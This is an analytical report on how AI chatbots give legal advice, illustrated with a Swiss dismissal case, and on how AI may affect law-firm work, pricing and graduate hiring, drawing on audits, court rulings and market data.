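Chatbots still often give legal advice. *Auditing Chatbots for Incursion into Professional Legal Practice* (Escher, Elliott and colleagues, 2026) tested 23 models with requests that a person needing legal help might type, based on 65 American court decisions about people who had practised law without a licence. In 58.4% of the answers, the models gave advice rather than only information. That figure is approximate because an AI model labelled the answers, and it agreed with the researchers less often than they agreed with each other. Newer models gave advice more often.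 The rate for Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, was 35.6 percentage points higher than for Claude Haiku 4.5, released in October 2025. Between the two releases, Anthropic dropped a written principle that told Claude to avoid seeming to give specific legal advice.

According to *LLMs & Legal Aid* (2025), lay people's questions to a chatbot often show that they expect an opinion on their own case.

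### A dismissal during illness

Suppose an office worker in Basel types: "I've been ill since 5 October and got my notice on 20 November. Can they do that?" She is in her fourth year with the company and is still ill. (The case is invented.)

Article 336c of the Swiss Code of Obligations protects employees who fall ill from dismissal for a limited period. The Swiss federal SME portal, a government site for small companies, gives this period as up to 30 days in the first year of service, 90 days from the second to the fifth and 180 days after that. *Sperrfristen und Kündigungsschutz (Art. 336c OR)* (2024), a leaflet by Basel's cantonal labour office (Amt für Wirtschaft und Arbeit), gives the example of an employee in the fourth year who falls ill on 14 September and is protected until 13 December, even if half fit for work from late October.

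By the same count, the office worker is protected until 2 January 2027. Notice given during the protected period is void, according to the English text of the article on the legal site Lawbrary, so the employer has to give it again. With the usual notice period of two months, a new letter on 4 January would end the job on 31 March instead of 31 January. A chatbot can work all of this out from the statute and a calendar, but she would have to tell it how long she has worked there, which she didn't mention.

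Other missing facts could change the answer. Teaching slides from the University of Zurich, *Ordentliche Kündigung*, list the conditions for protection, and the cantonal court of St Gallen dealt with repeated illness in *Entscheid Kantonsgericht, 09.06.2017* (2020).

| What the chatbot would need to ask | Answer that changes the result | Result |
|---|---|---|
| How long have you worked there? | Less than a year, probation over | Protection ended on 3 November; the notice is valid |
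| Are you still on probation? | Yes | No protection |
| When did the notice arrive? | Before 5 October | The notice is valid, but the notice period stops running while she is ill, for up to 90 days |
| Were you off sick earlier? | Yes, 60 days with the same illness | A relapse starts no new period, so the 90 days may have run out by early November |
| Did the employer give ordinary notice? | No, immediate dismissal for misconduct | Article 336c doesn't apply; the job ends at once and she can only claim money |
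| Could you do the same work elsewhere? | Yes, the problem is a conflict with the boss | A court may refuse protection |

Some of these answers require proof. Whether the second absence was a relapse depends on medical evidence, and the employer may distrust a certificate that a doctor wrote after the notice arrived. A chatbot can tell her to get a detailed certificate, but it can't predict what the doctor will write.

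Even with a clear legal answer, she still has to decide what to do. If she insists that the notice is void, she gains two months of employment, possibly without full pay, because sick pay follows separate rules and may run out sooner. After 2 January the employer can dismiss her for still being ill, according to a Federal Supreme Court ruling summarised in SwissRights' *OR Art. 336*. An offer of three months' salary and a good reference may therefore be worth more to her than having the notice treated as void.

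However, the Swiss Cancer League warns in *Kündigungsschutz bei Krankheit* that employees who sign a termination agreement may lose part of their unemployment benefit. It also treats a dismissal as valid if the employee gave up protection against dismissal during illness without being pressured. By contrast, the legal research service Omnilex cites authority that Article 336c cannot be changed to the employee's disadvantage and may apply even to termination agreements. A chatbot that found only one of these pages could give her a confident answer that the other contradicts.

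### Drawing out the facts

The best evidence on the first step comes from China. In *LexPilot* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026), 16 students read real cases for two minutes and then wrote about them from memory to a legal assistant. The eight law students mentioned 86.6% of the details that mattered to the dispute, while the other eight mentioned 68.1% in messages of about the same length. The sample is small, but the result is plausible because people without legal training are unlikely to know which facts matter.

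When a request lacked decisive facts, leading models flagged the omission in only 4% to 7% of cases, and in more than a third they predicted the court's ruling anyway.

Zhang and colleagues then measured how much the missing facts worsened models' predictions. They wrote two versions of a consultation for each of 432 civil cases, one complete and one without the decisive facts, and asked models whether the court would grant each claim fully, partly or not at all. They scored the answers on agreement with the real judgments, with 0 meaning no better than chance and 1 meaning perfect agreement.

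| Model | Incomplete facts, no questions | Incomplete facts, up to three rounds of questions | Complete facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.431 | 0.518 | 0.646 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.428 | 0.479 | 0.623 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.357 | 0.428 | 0.592 |

Missing facts lowered Claude Opus 5's score, and asking questions recovered about two fifths of the loss. When its questions didn't uncover the decisive facts, its score fell to 0.386, lower than if it had asked nothing. The test was easier than real practice because the researchers had told the models to ask when something was missing. Another AI also played a client who answered willingly, while real clients forget things and leave out what embarrasses them.

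A model's score on a well-posed question is a poor guide to how well it would help a client. Lou and Shin (2026) argue in *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* that legal benchmarks measure the most a model can do, because lawyers have already sorted the facts, while people without a lawyer depend on how it copes with a muddled story. Their experiment only weakly supports this. They added typos and sentences about beautiful scenery to 100 exam questions, and three small, older OpenAI models generally got more of them wrong. Current models probably cope better with typos, but no model can take account of a fact the client leaves out. Newer tests such as *DLawBench* (2026) have the AI interview a client, with a limited number of questions, before it writes its memo.

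The lawyers who reviewed chats for Escher and colleagues noticed the same weakness. One injury lawyer criticised chatbots for not asking people who had been in car accidents about neurological symptoms. Clients tend to talk about their broken bones, so a lawyer has to ask about other symptoms.

### Finding and applying the law

AI is better at the next two steps, though the best models still answer only a little over half of the hardest American research questions fully correctly. The task set by Drozdov and colleagues is close to what a client's problem requires, because the AI has to find the authorities itself instead of working from a prepared file. The office worker's case is easier to research because one article of the statute covers most of it.

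*LEXam* (2025) is the test of applying the law that comes closest to Swiss practice. It contains 7,537 exam questions in English and German on Swiss, European and international law. The questions supply the facts, so the test doesn't measure how well AI can gather them.

When the facts are complete, AI can match or beat a lawyer. *Evaluating the Role of Large Language Models in Legal Practice in India* (2025) compared the advice that several models and one human expert gave a client with a consumer complaint, and the expert scored lower than every model. The study used only one expert, and the paper suggests that the scoring may have rewarded detail over empathy and practical relevance. The result is still good evidence that AI can write a decent opinion on a simple, fully described case.

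Many legal rules, however, are deliberately vague. They may require an employer's conduct to be "reasonable" or forbid an "abusive" dismissal without listing every case. *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026) compared 26 models with people on 25 questions about what is reasonable. The models' judgements were mostly similar to people's, but they varied less and tended to favour companies and the government. That tendency would be bad for an employee asking about her employer, but it might matter little in court, because the study compared the models with ordinary participants, not judges.

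### Weighing risks and recommending a course

Escher and colleagues asked four lawyers to read ten chats each, on immigration, home repossession and personal injury. The lawyers' main complaint was that the chatbots answered the question as the user had put it. People about to lose their homes asked how to stop the sale, and models including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol suggested ways to stop it, such as filing for bankruptcy. The reviewing lawyer would first have found out whether the owner could afford to keep the house, or would do better to delay the sale and find a buyer. One reviewer called a step-by-step plan from Claude Fable 5 "worrying in its certainty".

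The immigration chats also raised the concern that legally correct advice can still be dangerous, for instance if an application draws the attention of officials who want to deport the applicant. A lawyer who handles such cases every week knows what the authorities are currently doing, which a model may not be able to learn from statutes.

Forty chats are too few to show how often these failures occur. The lawyers also didn't compare the chatbots with human advisers, so it's unclear from the results whether a lawyer with twenty minutes per client would have done better. Some of the advice was useful, such as lists of places to get help.

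Lay people are poor judges of legal advice from AI. *Objection Overruled! Lay People can Distinguish Large Language Models from Lawyers* (2024) found that participants who didn't know the source of the advice were more willing to act on a language model's than on a lawyer's. When asked to identify the source, they did better than chance but made many mistakes. The paper suggests that confident wording may be part of the appeal, though it doesn't make the advice correct.

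### What happens to people who rely on it

*Credible, Not Always Correct* (Owens, Çetinkaya and colleagues, 2026) collects 153 first-hand accounts from Reddit of people using AI for their own legal problems. Only 17.3% reported checking the output themselves, for example against another model, a legal source or a professional, though others may have checked without mentioning it. In 30 threads, people showed the AI's advice to other Reddit users while they could still change course. Success stories were most common when neither side had a lawyer and least common when the other side had one.

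People who post on Reddit are hardly typical, but court records give a broader picture. In *The New Pro Se*, Cohen-Sasson (2026) studied 2.8 million American federal civil cases, excluding prisoners' petitions. Plaintiffs without a lawyer brought 11.3% of the cases filed before ChatGPT's release and 16.9% of those filed afterwards. *AI, Specialization, and the Organization of Knowledge Work* (2026) found that the increase was largest in lawsuits that need a lot of drafting and small where lawyers are cheap or easy to find. In social security appeals, where the law caps representatives' fees, fewer people than before represented themselves.

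Cohen-Sasson then looked for signs of AI drafting in complaints that plaintiffs had written without a lawyer or a court form. The flagged complaints cited more law, with a median of 6.0 citations per 1,000 words against 4.4 in the others. But judges dismissed 61.1% of the flagged cases that had ended, compared with 53.6% of the others. Plaintiffs won 6.4% of the flagged cases that reached a clear judgment and 8.4% of the others, but only 47 flagged cases got that far, so this difference may be due to chance.

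AI may have helped people with weak cases sue when they otherwise wouldn't have, so these figures don't prove that it made the complaints worse. If so, the AI wrote the complaints competently but failed at an earlier step, by not advising the plaintiffs against suing. Lawyers regularly give that advice, even though they lose a fee by doing so.

### Who may give legal advice for money

Countries differ in how much legal work they reserve for lawyers:

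| | Advice on an individual case | Representing others in court |
|---|---|---|
| Switzerland | Generally open to anyone | Reserved for lawyers, with exceptions; cantons may admit other representatives in employment and tenancy cases |
| Germany | Reserved for lawyers and a few other groups, such as registered debt collectors | Mostly reserved for lawyers; in the higher civil courts, parties must have one |
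| United States | Reserved for lawyers, under definitions that vary by state | Reserved for lawyers; people may represent themselves |

The Swiss monopoly therefore covers only court work. The federal Lawyers Act regulates those who represent parties in court, and anybody may sell legal advice as long as they don't call themselves a lawyer. A company could already sell the office worker in Basel an AI opinion on her dismissal. She could also bring her claim herself, using a letter Claude drafted.

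Germany's Legal Services Act (*Rechtsdienstleistungsgesetz*) regulates work on someone else's specific matter when it requires a legal examination of the individual case. In 2021 the Federal Court of Justice allowed Smartlaw, an online contract generator, because it assembled standard clauses for typical situations and didn't examine anyone's particular case. A chatbot that reads a dismissal letter and calculates the protected period comes much closer to such an examination, and the Smartlaw ruling doesn't settle whether it counts as one.

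American courts are now considering how much legal advice AI can give. In *Nippon Life Insurance Co. v. OpenAI*, which Escher and colleagues describe, an insurer alleges that ChatGPT practised law without a licence when it advised a claimant and drafted dozens of her court filings. OpenAI replies that ChatGPT "is not a 'person,' but a tool". If OpenAI loses, legislators may step in, as they did in Texas after a federal court held in 1999 that Quicken Family Lawyer, a program for writing wills and similar documents, practised law. The Texas legislature responded by exempting software that carries a disclaimer.

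Liability also depends on who gives the advice. If a Swiss or German lawyer overlooks a deadline, the client can claim damages, and both countries require lawyers to insure against such claims. In the United States, a person who isn't a lawyer generally can't be liable for legal malpractice, because no lawyer-client relationship exists. A chatbot user has to rely on ordinary contract and consumer law. Even without a new law, though, a provider could voluntarily accept liability, and it could insure against it if it knew its error rate.

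### Secrecy and the Heppner ruling

Lawyers in Switzerland and Germany who reveal a client's secrets commit a crime. Companies that run chatbots have to follow data protection law, but they do not owe their users this kind of professional secrecy.

Bradley Heppner, a defendant in a New York criminal case, used Claude to work on his defence after receiving a grand jury subpoena. The FBI seized about 31 documents recording the exchanges, according to HSF Kramer's *New York court finds that client chats with Claude are not privileged* (2026). In February 2026 Judge Jed Rakoff ruled in *United States of America v. Bradley Heppner* (2026) that prosecutors could read the documents.

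Attorney-client privilege covers confidential communication between a client and a lawyer. Claude is not an attorney, and "that alone disposes of Heppner's claim of privilege", Rakoff wrote, as quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Defendant's Own AI Legal Research Isn't Protected by Attorney-Client Privilege* (2026). Heppner's exchanges with the consumer version of Claude also weren't confidential. O'Melveny's *S.D.N.Y. First-of-its-Kind Ruling* (2026) explains that the work product doctrine, which protects material prepared for a lawsuit, didn't apply because no lawyer had told Heppner to use Claude. It made no difference that he had typed in information from his lawyers and later gave them the results, according to Debevoise's *Judge Rakoff Issues Written Opinion that AI-Generated Documents Are Not Protected* (2026).

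The ruling is narrower than some headlines suggested. Venable's *AI, Privilege, and the Heppner Ruling* (2026) points out that Rakoff applied long-standing rules and did not hold that every use of AI forfeits protection. A client whose lawyer told them to use a confidential system would have a better argument for protection. Other courts also don't have to follow the ruling, because it is the decision of one trial judge. Swiss courts can also order the parties to a lawsuit to produce documents, except correspondence with a lawyer. But the office worker in Basel is less exposed than an American litigant, because Switzerland has no broad exchange of documents before trial.

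Good legal advice can depend on facts that users need to keep secret. The immigration lawyer in Escher and colleagues' audit objected when a chatbot asked about overstayed visas and arrests, although a lawyer would need to ask about them too. As chatbots get better at asking the right questions, users will disclose more information that could harm them, and in the United States prosecutors may be able to read it.

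### What could change, and who could change it

Better models could remove several of these limits. Developers can train a model to prompt the user for a missing length of service before answering, and test it for bias towards employers. Access to Swiss commentaries depends on contracts with publishers. Anthropic's change of principle shows that a developer can quickly lift a limit it set itself.

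Better models won't change the rules on court representation, privilege and professional secrecy, or Germany's restrictions on legal advice. Even an AI that never made a mistake would not be an attorney under Rakoff's reasoning. Legislators can change such rules, as Texas did, and courts can reinterpret them. Switzerland has few restrictions on legal advice, so Swiss lawyers who mainly advise have less legal protection from AI competitors than their German or American colleagues.

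AI is weakest at interviewing a client for the first time and judging what the client should do, which are also the steps that beginners at large firms traditionally do least. A young lawyer in a small practice, who may talk to clients from the first week, already does more of this work.

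## Whether cheaper legal work means fewer lawyers

When AI shortens the work on each matter, a law firm needs as many junior lawyers as before only if it takes on more matters. How many more depends on the share of junior hours that AI removes. If that share is s, total junior hours stay the same when

growth in the number of matters = s / (1 − s)

In an invented example, a firm handles 100 matters a year, each with ten hours of junior work, and AI removes 40% of those hours. The same 1,000 hours would then cover about 167 matters, so the firm would need 67% more matters to keep its junior lawyers as busy as before. The required growth rises faster than the saving, from 25% if AI removes 20% of the hours to 150% if it removes 60%.

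Whether clients bring that much more work depends on the price and on how strongly they react to it. Economists measure the reaction by the price elasticity of demand, roughly the percentage by which demand grows when the price falls by 1%. If the elasticity is constant,

matters after ÷ matters before = (price after ÷ price before)^(−elasticity)

If the price per matter falls by 20%, the number of matters will rise by 67% only if the price elasticity of demand is about 2.3, because 0.8 to the power of −2.3 is 1.67. Clients would then spend a third more on legal work in total. If the firm passed on the full 40% saving as a lower price, an elasticity of 1 would be enough. If it cut the price by only 10%, the elasticity would have to be 4.8. A firm that keeps most of the saving as profit is therefore less likely to attract enough new clients to fill its juniors' time.

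Checking changes the result, provided that juniors do it:

| Share of the saved time that juniors spend checking AI's work | Net saving in junior hours per matter | Growth in matters needed | Elasticity needed if the price falls by 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40% | 67% | 2.3 |
| A quarter | 30% | 43% | 1.6 |
| Half | 20% | 25% | 1.0 |

If a partner does the checking, the first row applies to juniors no matter how long the checking takes. Checking also costs money, so the price may fall by less than 20%.

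### How much time AI saves

In PwC's latest annual survey, Britain's 100 largest law firms estimated that AI could eventually save about 18% of their chargeable hours, up from 16% a year earlier (Rose, 2026). They would need 22% more matters to make up for the lost hours. PwC's *Legal services, rewritten by AI* puts the practical ceiling on savings at close to 20%. Companies' own lawyers expect more, with the 121 senior legal leaders surveyed for Deloitte's *AI set to reshape legal work, law firm pricing and legal careers* predicting that AI would save or automate 28% of legal work within two to three years. Offsetting that would take 39% more matters.

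These are expectations, and the savings workers have reported so far are much lower. *From Model Design to Organizational Design* (2025) cites a 2024 study of eleven occupations in Denmark, where chatbot users reported saving about 2.8% of their working hours. That was before agents like Claude Cowork, so the saving is probably larger now. But while two thirds of the British firms have implemented AI, only 8% report making money from it. In a survey covered by Above the Law, only a quarter of lawyers predicted fewer billable hours per matter.

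The speed of the change is also important. A 22% increase in matters over five years is about 4% a year. Offsetting Deloitte's 28% within three years would require growth of almost 12% a year. Billable hours at American firms have grown by an average of only 0.6% a year since 2010, according to Thomson Reuters' *2026 Report on the State of the US Legal Market* (2026).

A firm-wide average also understates the effect on junior lawyers. If juniors work half of a firm's hours and the entire 18% comes out of their half, they lose 36% of their work. The firm then needs 56% more matters to keep them as busy as before.

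### Whether fees have fallen

Hourly fees are still rising. American firms raised the rates they negotiated with clients by 7.3% in 2025, more than twice the rate of inflation, according to Thomson Reuters. Rose reports that fees per chargeable hour in Britain rose 2.6% to 6.6%, depending on firm size.

But the price of a matter depends on the hours billed as well as the hourly rate. If AI cuts the hours spent on a contract by 40% and the firm charges 7.3% more per hour, the contract costs 36% less. The calculation requires the price clients pay for comparable matters, which neither survey tracks.

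Average rates can also rise without any client paying more. Suppose a firm sells 100 hours at $1,000 and 100 hours at $600, an average of $800. If clients move half of the $600 work elsewhere, the average rises to $867. *AI, Specialization, and the Organization of Knowledge Work* suggests that a similar shift may be happening at the 100 highest-earning American firms, whose revenue grew by 13% in 2025 while hours in a sample of 50 of them grew by 0.1%.

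Some clients have found cheaper legal work by changing firms, which moves lawyers' jobs to other firms instead of eliminating them. These clients moved routine and some moderately complex matters to firms that often charge 40% less, and on average paid less per hour in 2025 than in 2024. The cheaper firms hired to keep up: midsize firms and those ranked 101 to 200 have each increased their headcount by more than 8% since January 2023, compared with about 5% at the top 100.

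Under Germany's statutory fee scale, drafting a document faster doesn't automatically lower the price. When the price stays the same, the firm keeps the saving, and people who couldn't afford a lawyer before still can't afford one.

### Whether the current boom comes from lower prices

Lawyers at large American firms worked 4.8% more hours in the first half of 2026 than a year earlier, and the firms' revenue rose 12.4%, according to Wells Fargo figures in LawFuel's *US Law Firm Revenue Jumps 12.4% in First Half of 2026* (2026). Thomson Reuters had forecast in January that demand would be shrinking by the middle of the year.

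This growth is good for associates, but it is weak evidence that lower prices bring in new clients, because rates rose at the same time. A meaningful part of the extra work came from investment in AI itself, such as building data centres and raising capital for them. Thomson Reuters attributes much of the 2025 growth to tariffs, trade wars and regulatory upheaval. Clients needed help with these new problems, and their demand may fall when the investment boom ends or trade policy settles.

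There is also little sign that AI has reduced demand for law firms' hours. If it had, the fields where AI does best should have lost the most hours since 2022. *AI, Specialization, and the Organization of Knowledge Work* found only a modest link between higher AI test scores and lost billable hours at large firms. Patent and tax work, where AI scores well, had mostly fallen behind other fields before generative AI was widely available.

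### How much unmet need could become paid work

Chang's 92% figure for low-income Americans' unmet legal needs doesn't show how many people would hire a lawyer at a given price. A tenant disputing a $500 deposit has a legal problem but no good reason to pay a lawyer $400 to solve it.

AI may also lower prices least where the need for legal help is greatest. PwC estimated that 22% of British legal fees come from work that is relatively easy to automate and that clients could take in-house, such as large companies' commercial contracts and patent drafting (Legal Futures, *PwC*). Another 39% comes from work that is hard to automate and that clients can't easily do themselves. Much of this work is for consumers and small businesses, including employment and family cases. Large companies already have lawyers, so making their contracts cheaper does little for people who have none.

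PwC still expects the British legal market to grow, partly because firms can use the freed hours to serve new demand. That is possible, but 78% of the legal leaders in Deloitte's survey named lower costs as the main benefit they want from their outside providers' use of AI. Clients who want lower costs are unlikely to increase their total spending by a third, which the example with a 20% price cut requires.

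### What earlier software did to legal jobs

Electronic document review is the closest precedent. Shannon Capone Kirk, who later ran the e-discovery practice at the law firm Ropes & Gray, told WGBH (2017) that in her first job, in the late 1990s, she spent weeks in a warehouse or conference room reading paper documents and marking the relevant ones with Post-it notes. Software then took over much of the search. An article reposted by ComplexDiscovery cites a study in which software found 95% of the relevant documents and people found 51%. Even so, the number of jobs for paralegals and legal support workers grew faster than the American labour force, rising by more than 50,000 after 2000.

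ABA Journal's *Paralegal jobs being overtaken by technology, analysis reports* describes an Associated Press analysis that found technology taking over much of paralegals' work. Two years earlier, the government had forecast 18% growth in paralegal jobs.

The precedent offers young lawyers some reassurance, but less than the job numbers alone would. Companies were producing far more emails and files in those years, so the amount of material to search grew along with the speed of searching. People also still had to read the documents the early programs selected and write the memo, whereas current AI can do a first version of both. The job numbers also cover paralegals rather than associates, so they don't show what happened to law graduates.

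The 2008 financial crisis did more visible damage to legal jobs. Companies had less access to credit, bought less outside legal help and relied more on their own lawyers, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. Law firms cut staff, and fees rose much more slowly for over a decade. A recession now could be worse for firms, because AI would help companies keep the work they brought in-house.

### Who keeps the savings

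Profits at the average American firm rose 13% in 2025, while the number of lawyers grew 2.9%. Thomson Reuters points out that firms collect only 85.6% of the value of associates' recorded time, so AI can take over some of the unpaid part without reducing revenue. For an associate who records 1,800 hours a year, that part comes to about 260 hours. Firms can therefore save a fairly large amount of time before they lose any income or have a financial reason to hire fewer people.

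But AI also costs money. The Law Reporters' *Rising Expenses, AI Investments Offset Strong Demand and Billing Rate Growth* (2026) reports that in the first quarter, higher expenses, including spending on AI, and falling productivity used up much of what American firms gained from higher billing rates.

The global law firm Freshfields is one of the largest firms to commit itself to Claude. On 23 April 2026, it announced a multi-year agreement with Anthropic to deploy Claude across 33 offices (Freshfields, 2026). The firm had already given 5,700 employees access, and their use of it rose by about 500% in six weeks. The two companies are developing agents for legal research, contract review, drafting and due diligence, which make up most of the work associates traditionally start on. Freshfields promises clients "faster, more precise and more scalable legal services", but does not promise lower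 prices. If it charges the same for a faster service, its partners keep the saving. Under the agreement, Freshfields also works with Anthropic's lawyers to provide legal services for Anthropic, so the company that makes Claude still uses an outside law firm.

### Work that companies take in-house

Clients can keep the saving themselves by doing the work in their own legal departments. This pays off only above a certain volume, because a department has fixed costs:

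minimum volume = fixed cost per year ÷ (outside price − inside cost per contract)

In a hypothetical example, a company spends $200,000 a year on an in-house lawyer and software. Each contract costs $1,500 at a law firm, or an additional $500 in-house, so the company needs 200 contracts a year to break even on doing the work itself. If AI lowers the additional in-house cost to $300, it needs only 167. But if the law firm also uses AI and cuts its price to $900, the company needs about 333. AI can therefore move work from law firms to in-house lawyers or the other way.

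Surveys of companies are also mixed. SCCA reports that nearly two thirds of corporate lawyers expect to rely less on outside firms. But Bloomberg Law's *Legal Teams Lean More on Outside Providers and AI, Survey Shows* (2026) reported that 47% of legal chiefs were using outside providers to handle extra work and risk, up from 32% a year earlier. Companies may well be doing more routine work themselves and buying more help with new problems.

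Employment data do not yet show lawyers leaving law firms at a faster rate. Among American lawyers employed in the private sector, the share working outside law firms rose from 22.8% in 2010 to 28.7% in 2019, but was only 29.0% in 2024, according to *AI, Specialization, and the Organization of Knowledge Work*. These figures end more than a year before Anthropic's legal plugin came out. They also would not reflect a legal department handling twice as many contracts with the same staff, which is the plugin's purpose, because the law firm would lose work without any in-house job being added.

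### AI-based law firms and people without lawyers

Logan Brown, a former Cooley lawyer, founded Soxton in June 2025 to serve startups with AI, a small team of lawyers and fixed fees. Soxton charges $20 a month for contract templates and $100 for a lawyer to review a contract within four hours, according to LawFuel's *Legal AI's New Kid on the Block*. Brown's first firm charged $600 an hour for her time, so $100 would have paid for ten minutes of it.

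It is hard to tell from Soxton's own figures whether the company creates legal work or takes it from other firms. It had served more than 270 businesses by December 2025 and saved them an average of $45,000 each in their first month, according to Artificial Lawyer's *NewMod Soxton Raises $2.5m For Startup Legal Needs* (2025). In Artificial Lawyer's *AL Interview* (2026), Brown places the company between big law firms and a Google search, for founders who don't want to spend their funding on big-firm fees. If these founders would otherwise have paid a law firm the $45,000, Soxton took that work from the firm. If they would have used Google instead, Soxton found new demand but didn't save them that money.

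The view that lower prices will keep lawyers busy is most likely to hold at firms like this. Suppose a review used to take a lawyer two hours at $600 an hour and now takes 20 minutes and costs $100. (Both durations are invented.) Lawyers need six times as many reviews to stay as busy, but the price has fallen by 92%, so a price elasticity of demand of about 0.7 is enough. A big firm that cuts hours by 40% and the price by 20% needs more than three times that elasticity.

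In *My first law firm billed clients $600 per hour* (Brown, 2026), a September commentary for Fortune, Brown recalls that her first task was to check that signature lines were the same length across 18 sets of documents. She predicts that many big firms will be "skeletons of themselves" in a decade, and that young lawyers will have many more ways to use their skills. She is promoting Soxton, a competitor to those firms, and writes that it gets hundreds of applications every day. Soxton has a small team of lawyers, which suggests that many more people want such jobs than can get one.

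England has AI-based firms for consumers too. Goodman reports in the Law Society Gazette that in February 2026 LawFairy became the second to get a licence from the solicitors' regulator. It completes cases that fit fixed rules. When a case needs judgement or negotiation, it prepares the file for a traditional law firm, which could bring lawyers some clients who would otherwise have done nothing.

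Other people keep the whole saving by not using a lawyer. After ChatGPT's release, US federal lawsuits by plaintiffs without a lawyer rose from 4,152 to 6,423 per quarter, while lawsuits by those with a lawyer fell from 31,654 to 30,637, according to Cohen-Sasson. Even if that whole fall came from people switching to AI, it would explain less than half of the increase, so most of the new plaintiffs probably wouldn't have hired a lawyer anyway. The companies and authorities they sue usually need one, so these lawsuits may create more work for lawyers than they take away.

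### Which figures would decide it

Both forecasts accept that AI reduces the hours in a matter. They part over whether the number of matters will grow enough to compensate, and whether juniors will get their share of the remaining work. Three quantities determine the result:

junior hours = number of matters × hours per matter × juniors' share of those hours

Suppose that over five years a firm's matters grow by 20%, hours per matter fall by 18%, and juniors' share of those hours drops from 50% to 45%. (These figures are invented, apart from the 18% that British firms expect.) Total hours fall by less than 2%, so the firm looks almost unchanged from outside, but junior hours fall by 11%.

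Most published surveys report only total hours and hourly rates, which aren't enough to separate these effects. Law firms' billing systems record how many matters they open, what each one costs and who works on it. The optimists are right if the firms that use AI most lower their prices, the number of matters they handle then grows by more than s/(1−s), and juniors' share of hours holds steady. If total hours hold up but juniors' share falls, entry-level jobs can shrink even while the profession grows.

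## What graduate hiring shows so far

Most law graduates still find work, but large firms in the United States, Australia and Germany have become more cautious about hiring beginners. The slowdown began before Anthropic released its legal plugin, so the plugin can't have started it. Older AI tools and firms' expectations of newer ones may have contributed. One large Australian firm has said publicly that it took fewer graduates partly because of AI.

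### When firms chose the graduates now starting work

Large American firms mostly hire through summer programmes. Students work at a firm in the summer before their final year of law school, and the firm then nearly always offers them a permanent job. Firms made such an offer to 97% of their summer associates in 2025, according to NALP's *Law Student Recruiting Moves Earlier as Employer-Sponsored Hiring Expands, New Report Finds* (2026). The members of NALP, the National Association for Law Placement, are law school careers staff and law firm recruiters. Firms made 85% of their offers for summer 2026 places before July 2025, when the students had just finished their first year.

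| Graduating class | When large firms mostly chose it | Median summer offers per office | Chosen before the plugin? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 2023 | 7 | Yes |
| 2026 | 2024 | 6 | Yes |
| 2027 | First half of 2025 | 4 | Yes |
| 2028 | First half of 2026 | Not yet published | No |

Offers per office were falling well before February 2026. ABA Journal's *Didn't get a summer associate offer* attributed the 2024 figure, then the lowest since 1993, to an uncertain economy and to firms having hired too many people in 2021 and 2022.

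Total offers for summer 2026 rose by 0.4%, and students accepted 52% of them, up from 49% the year before. If both figures cover the same firms, about 6% more students accepted a place. The median number of offers per office fell, which makes the latest round look worse than it was, but some offices must have made more offers.

Early recruiting results since the plugin's release are also hard to interpret. Bloomberg Government's *Cooley Dials Down Recruiting Pressure Cooker for Summer Program* reports that the American firm Cooley expects its 2027 summer programme to be 30% to 40% smaller than its 2026 programme. But Cooley also expects its first-year class of 2028 to be at least as large as earlier ones, because it will recruit more students later in their studies. If other firms do the same, summer programme size will become a poor measure of entry-level hiring.

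### The American class of 2025

The United States has the most complete figures. NALP collects data on more than 97% of graduates from accredited law schools, about ten months after they finish. *Jobs & JDs Employment for the Class of 2025* (Gray and Taylor, 2026) reports that 92.8% of the class of 2025 had a job on 16 March 2026, second only to the class of 2024, at 93.4%. This figure includes part-time and non-legal work, although 98% of the jobs were full-time. A record 84.6% of graduates had jobs that normally require admission to the bar.

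The number of jobs nevertheless fell by 2,716:

| Employer | Jobs, class of 2025 | Change from class of 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Law firms | 19,869 | −941 (−4.5%) |
| Firms with more than 500 lawyers (included above) | 6,588 | about −540 (−7.5%) |
| Government, without court clerkships | about 3,900 | about −670 (−14.6%) |
| Court clerkships | 3,253 | about −290 (−8.3%) |
| Public interest organisations | 2,945 | about −475 (−13.9%) |
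| Business | 2,180 | about −290 (−11.9%) |
| Education | 445 | −39 (−8.1%) |
| All employers | 32,619 | −2,716 (−7.7%) |

Law firms account for about a third of the loss. A large part of the rest has nothing to do with AI. The Trump administration froze federal hiring in January 2025, and agencies withdrew offers students had already accepted. Jobs in the federal government's competitive entry programmes for graduates dropped from 317 to 50. Funding cuts then hit public interest organisations. Washington, where many of these employers are, lost 13.2% of its entry-level jobs.

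NALP counts the jobs that graduates took, not the number of openings. The class of 2025 was 7.0% smaller than the one before. If it had found work at the same rate, the number of jobs taken would have fallen by about 2,500 without any employer wanting fewer people. The headline loss of 2,700 jobs is therefore weak evidence of falling demand. But James Leipold, who used to run NALP, argues in *The Job Market for New Law Grads Has Always Been About Supply* that a larger class would have done considerably worse. If a class as large as that of 2024 had competed for the same number of jobs, about 86% would have found one.

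He is probably right about the federal government, where students lost offers they already had. The data are less clear for the largest law firms. These firms hired about 18% of all graduates in both years, so their intake shrank in proportion to the class. But they pay the highest salaries and could have hired lower-ranked applicants if they had wanted the same number.

Another count, SurePoint's *2026 Law School Hiring Report* (2026), shows almost no fall in graduate hiring at the 200 American firms with the highest revenue. These firms hired 7,489 new graduates in 2022, 7,640 in 2023, 7,417 in 2024 and 7,426 in 2025, according to Artificial Lawyer's *New Associate Hiring is Flat* (2026). NALP sorts firms by number of lawyers instead of revenue, and a merger can move a firm into another size category, so the two counts needn't agree. In SurePoint's figures, hiring stayed flat over four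 very busy years, even as firms took on more work.

Law firms seem to have shifted from hiring new graduates towards hiring experienced associates. Firm Prospects, which tracks 4,000 firms, found that 49% of the associates hired in 2025 came from other firms and 38% straight from law school, according to ABA Journal's *Firms are pivoting toward associates with more experience, new report says*. In each of the two previous years, new graduates had made up 46%. Since total associate hiring also fell by about 5%, these shares imply that firms hired about a fifth fewer graduates than in 2024. Neither NALP nor SurePoint found a drop nearly that large, so the shift may be real but is probably smaller than these shares suggest.

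Law360's *BigLaw Talent Flows To AI Firms, Often Beyond Legal* reports that dozens of experienced lawyers have left top firms in 2026 for Harvey, Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies, often for work outside the legal field. These departures are few compared with the more than 7,000 new associates a year, but they show that AI companies value legal experience, which new graduates don't have yet.

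### MinterEllison and other Australian firms

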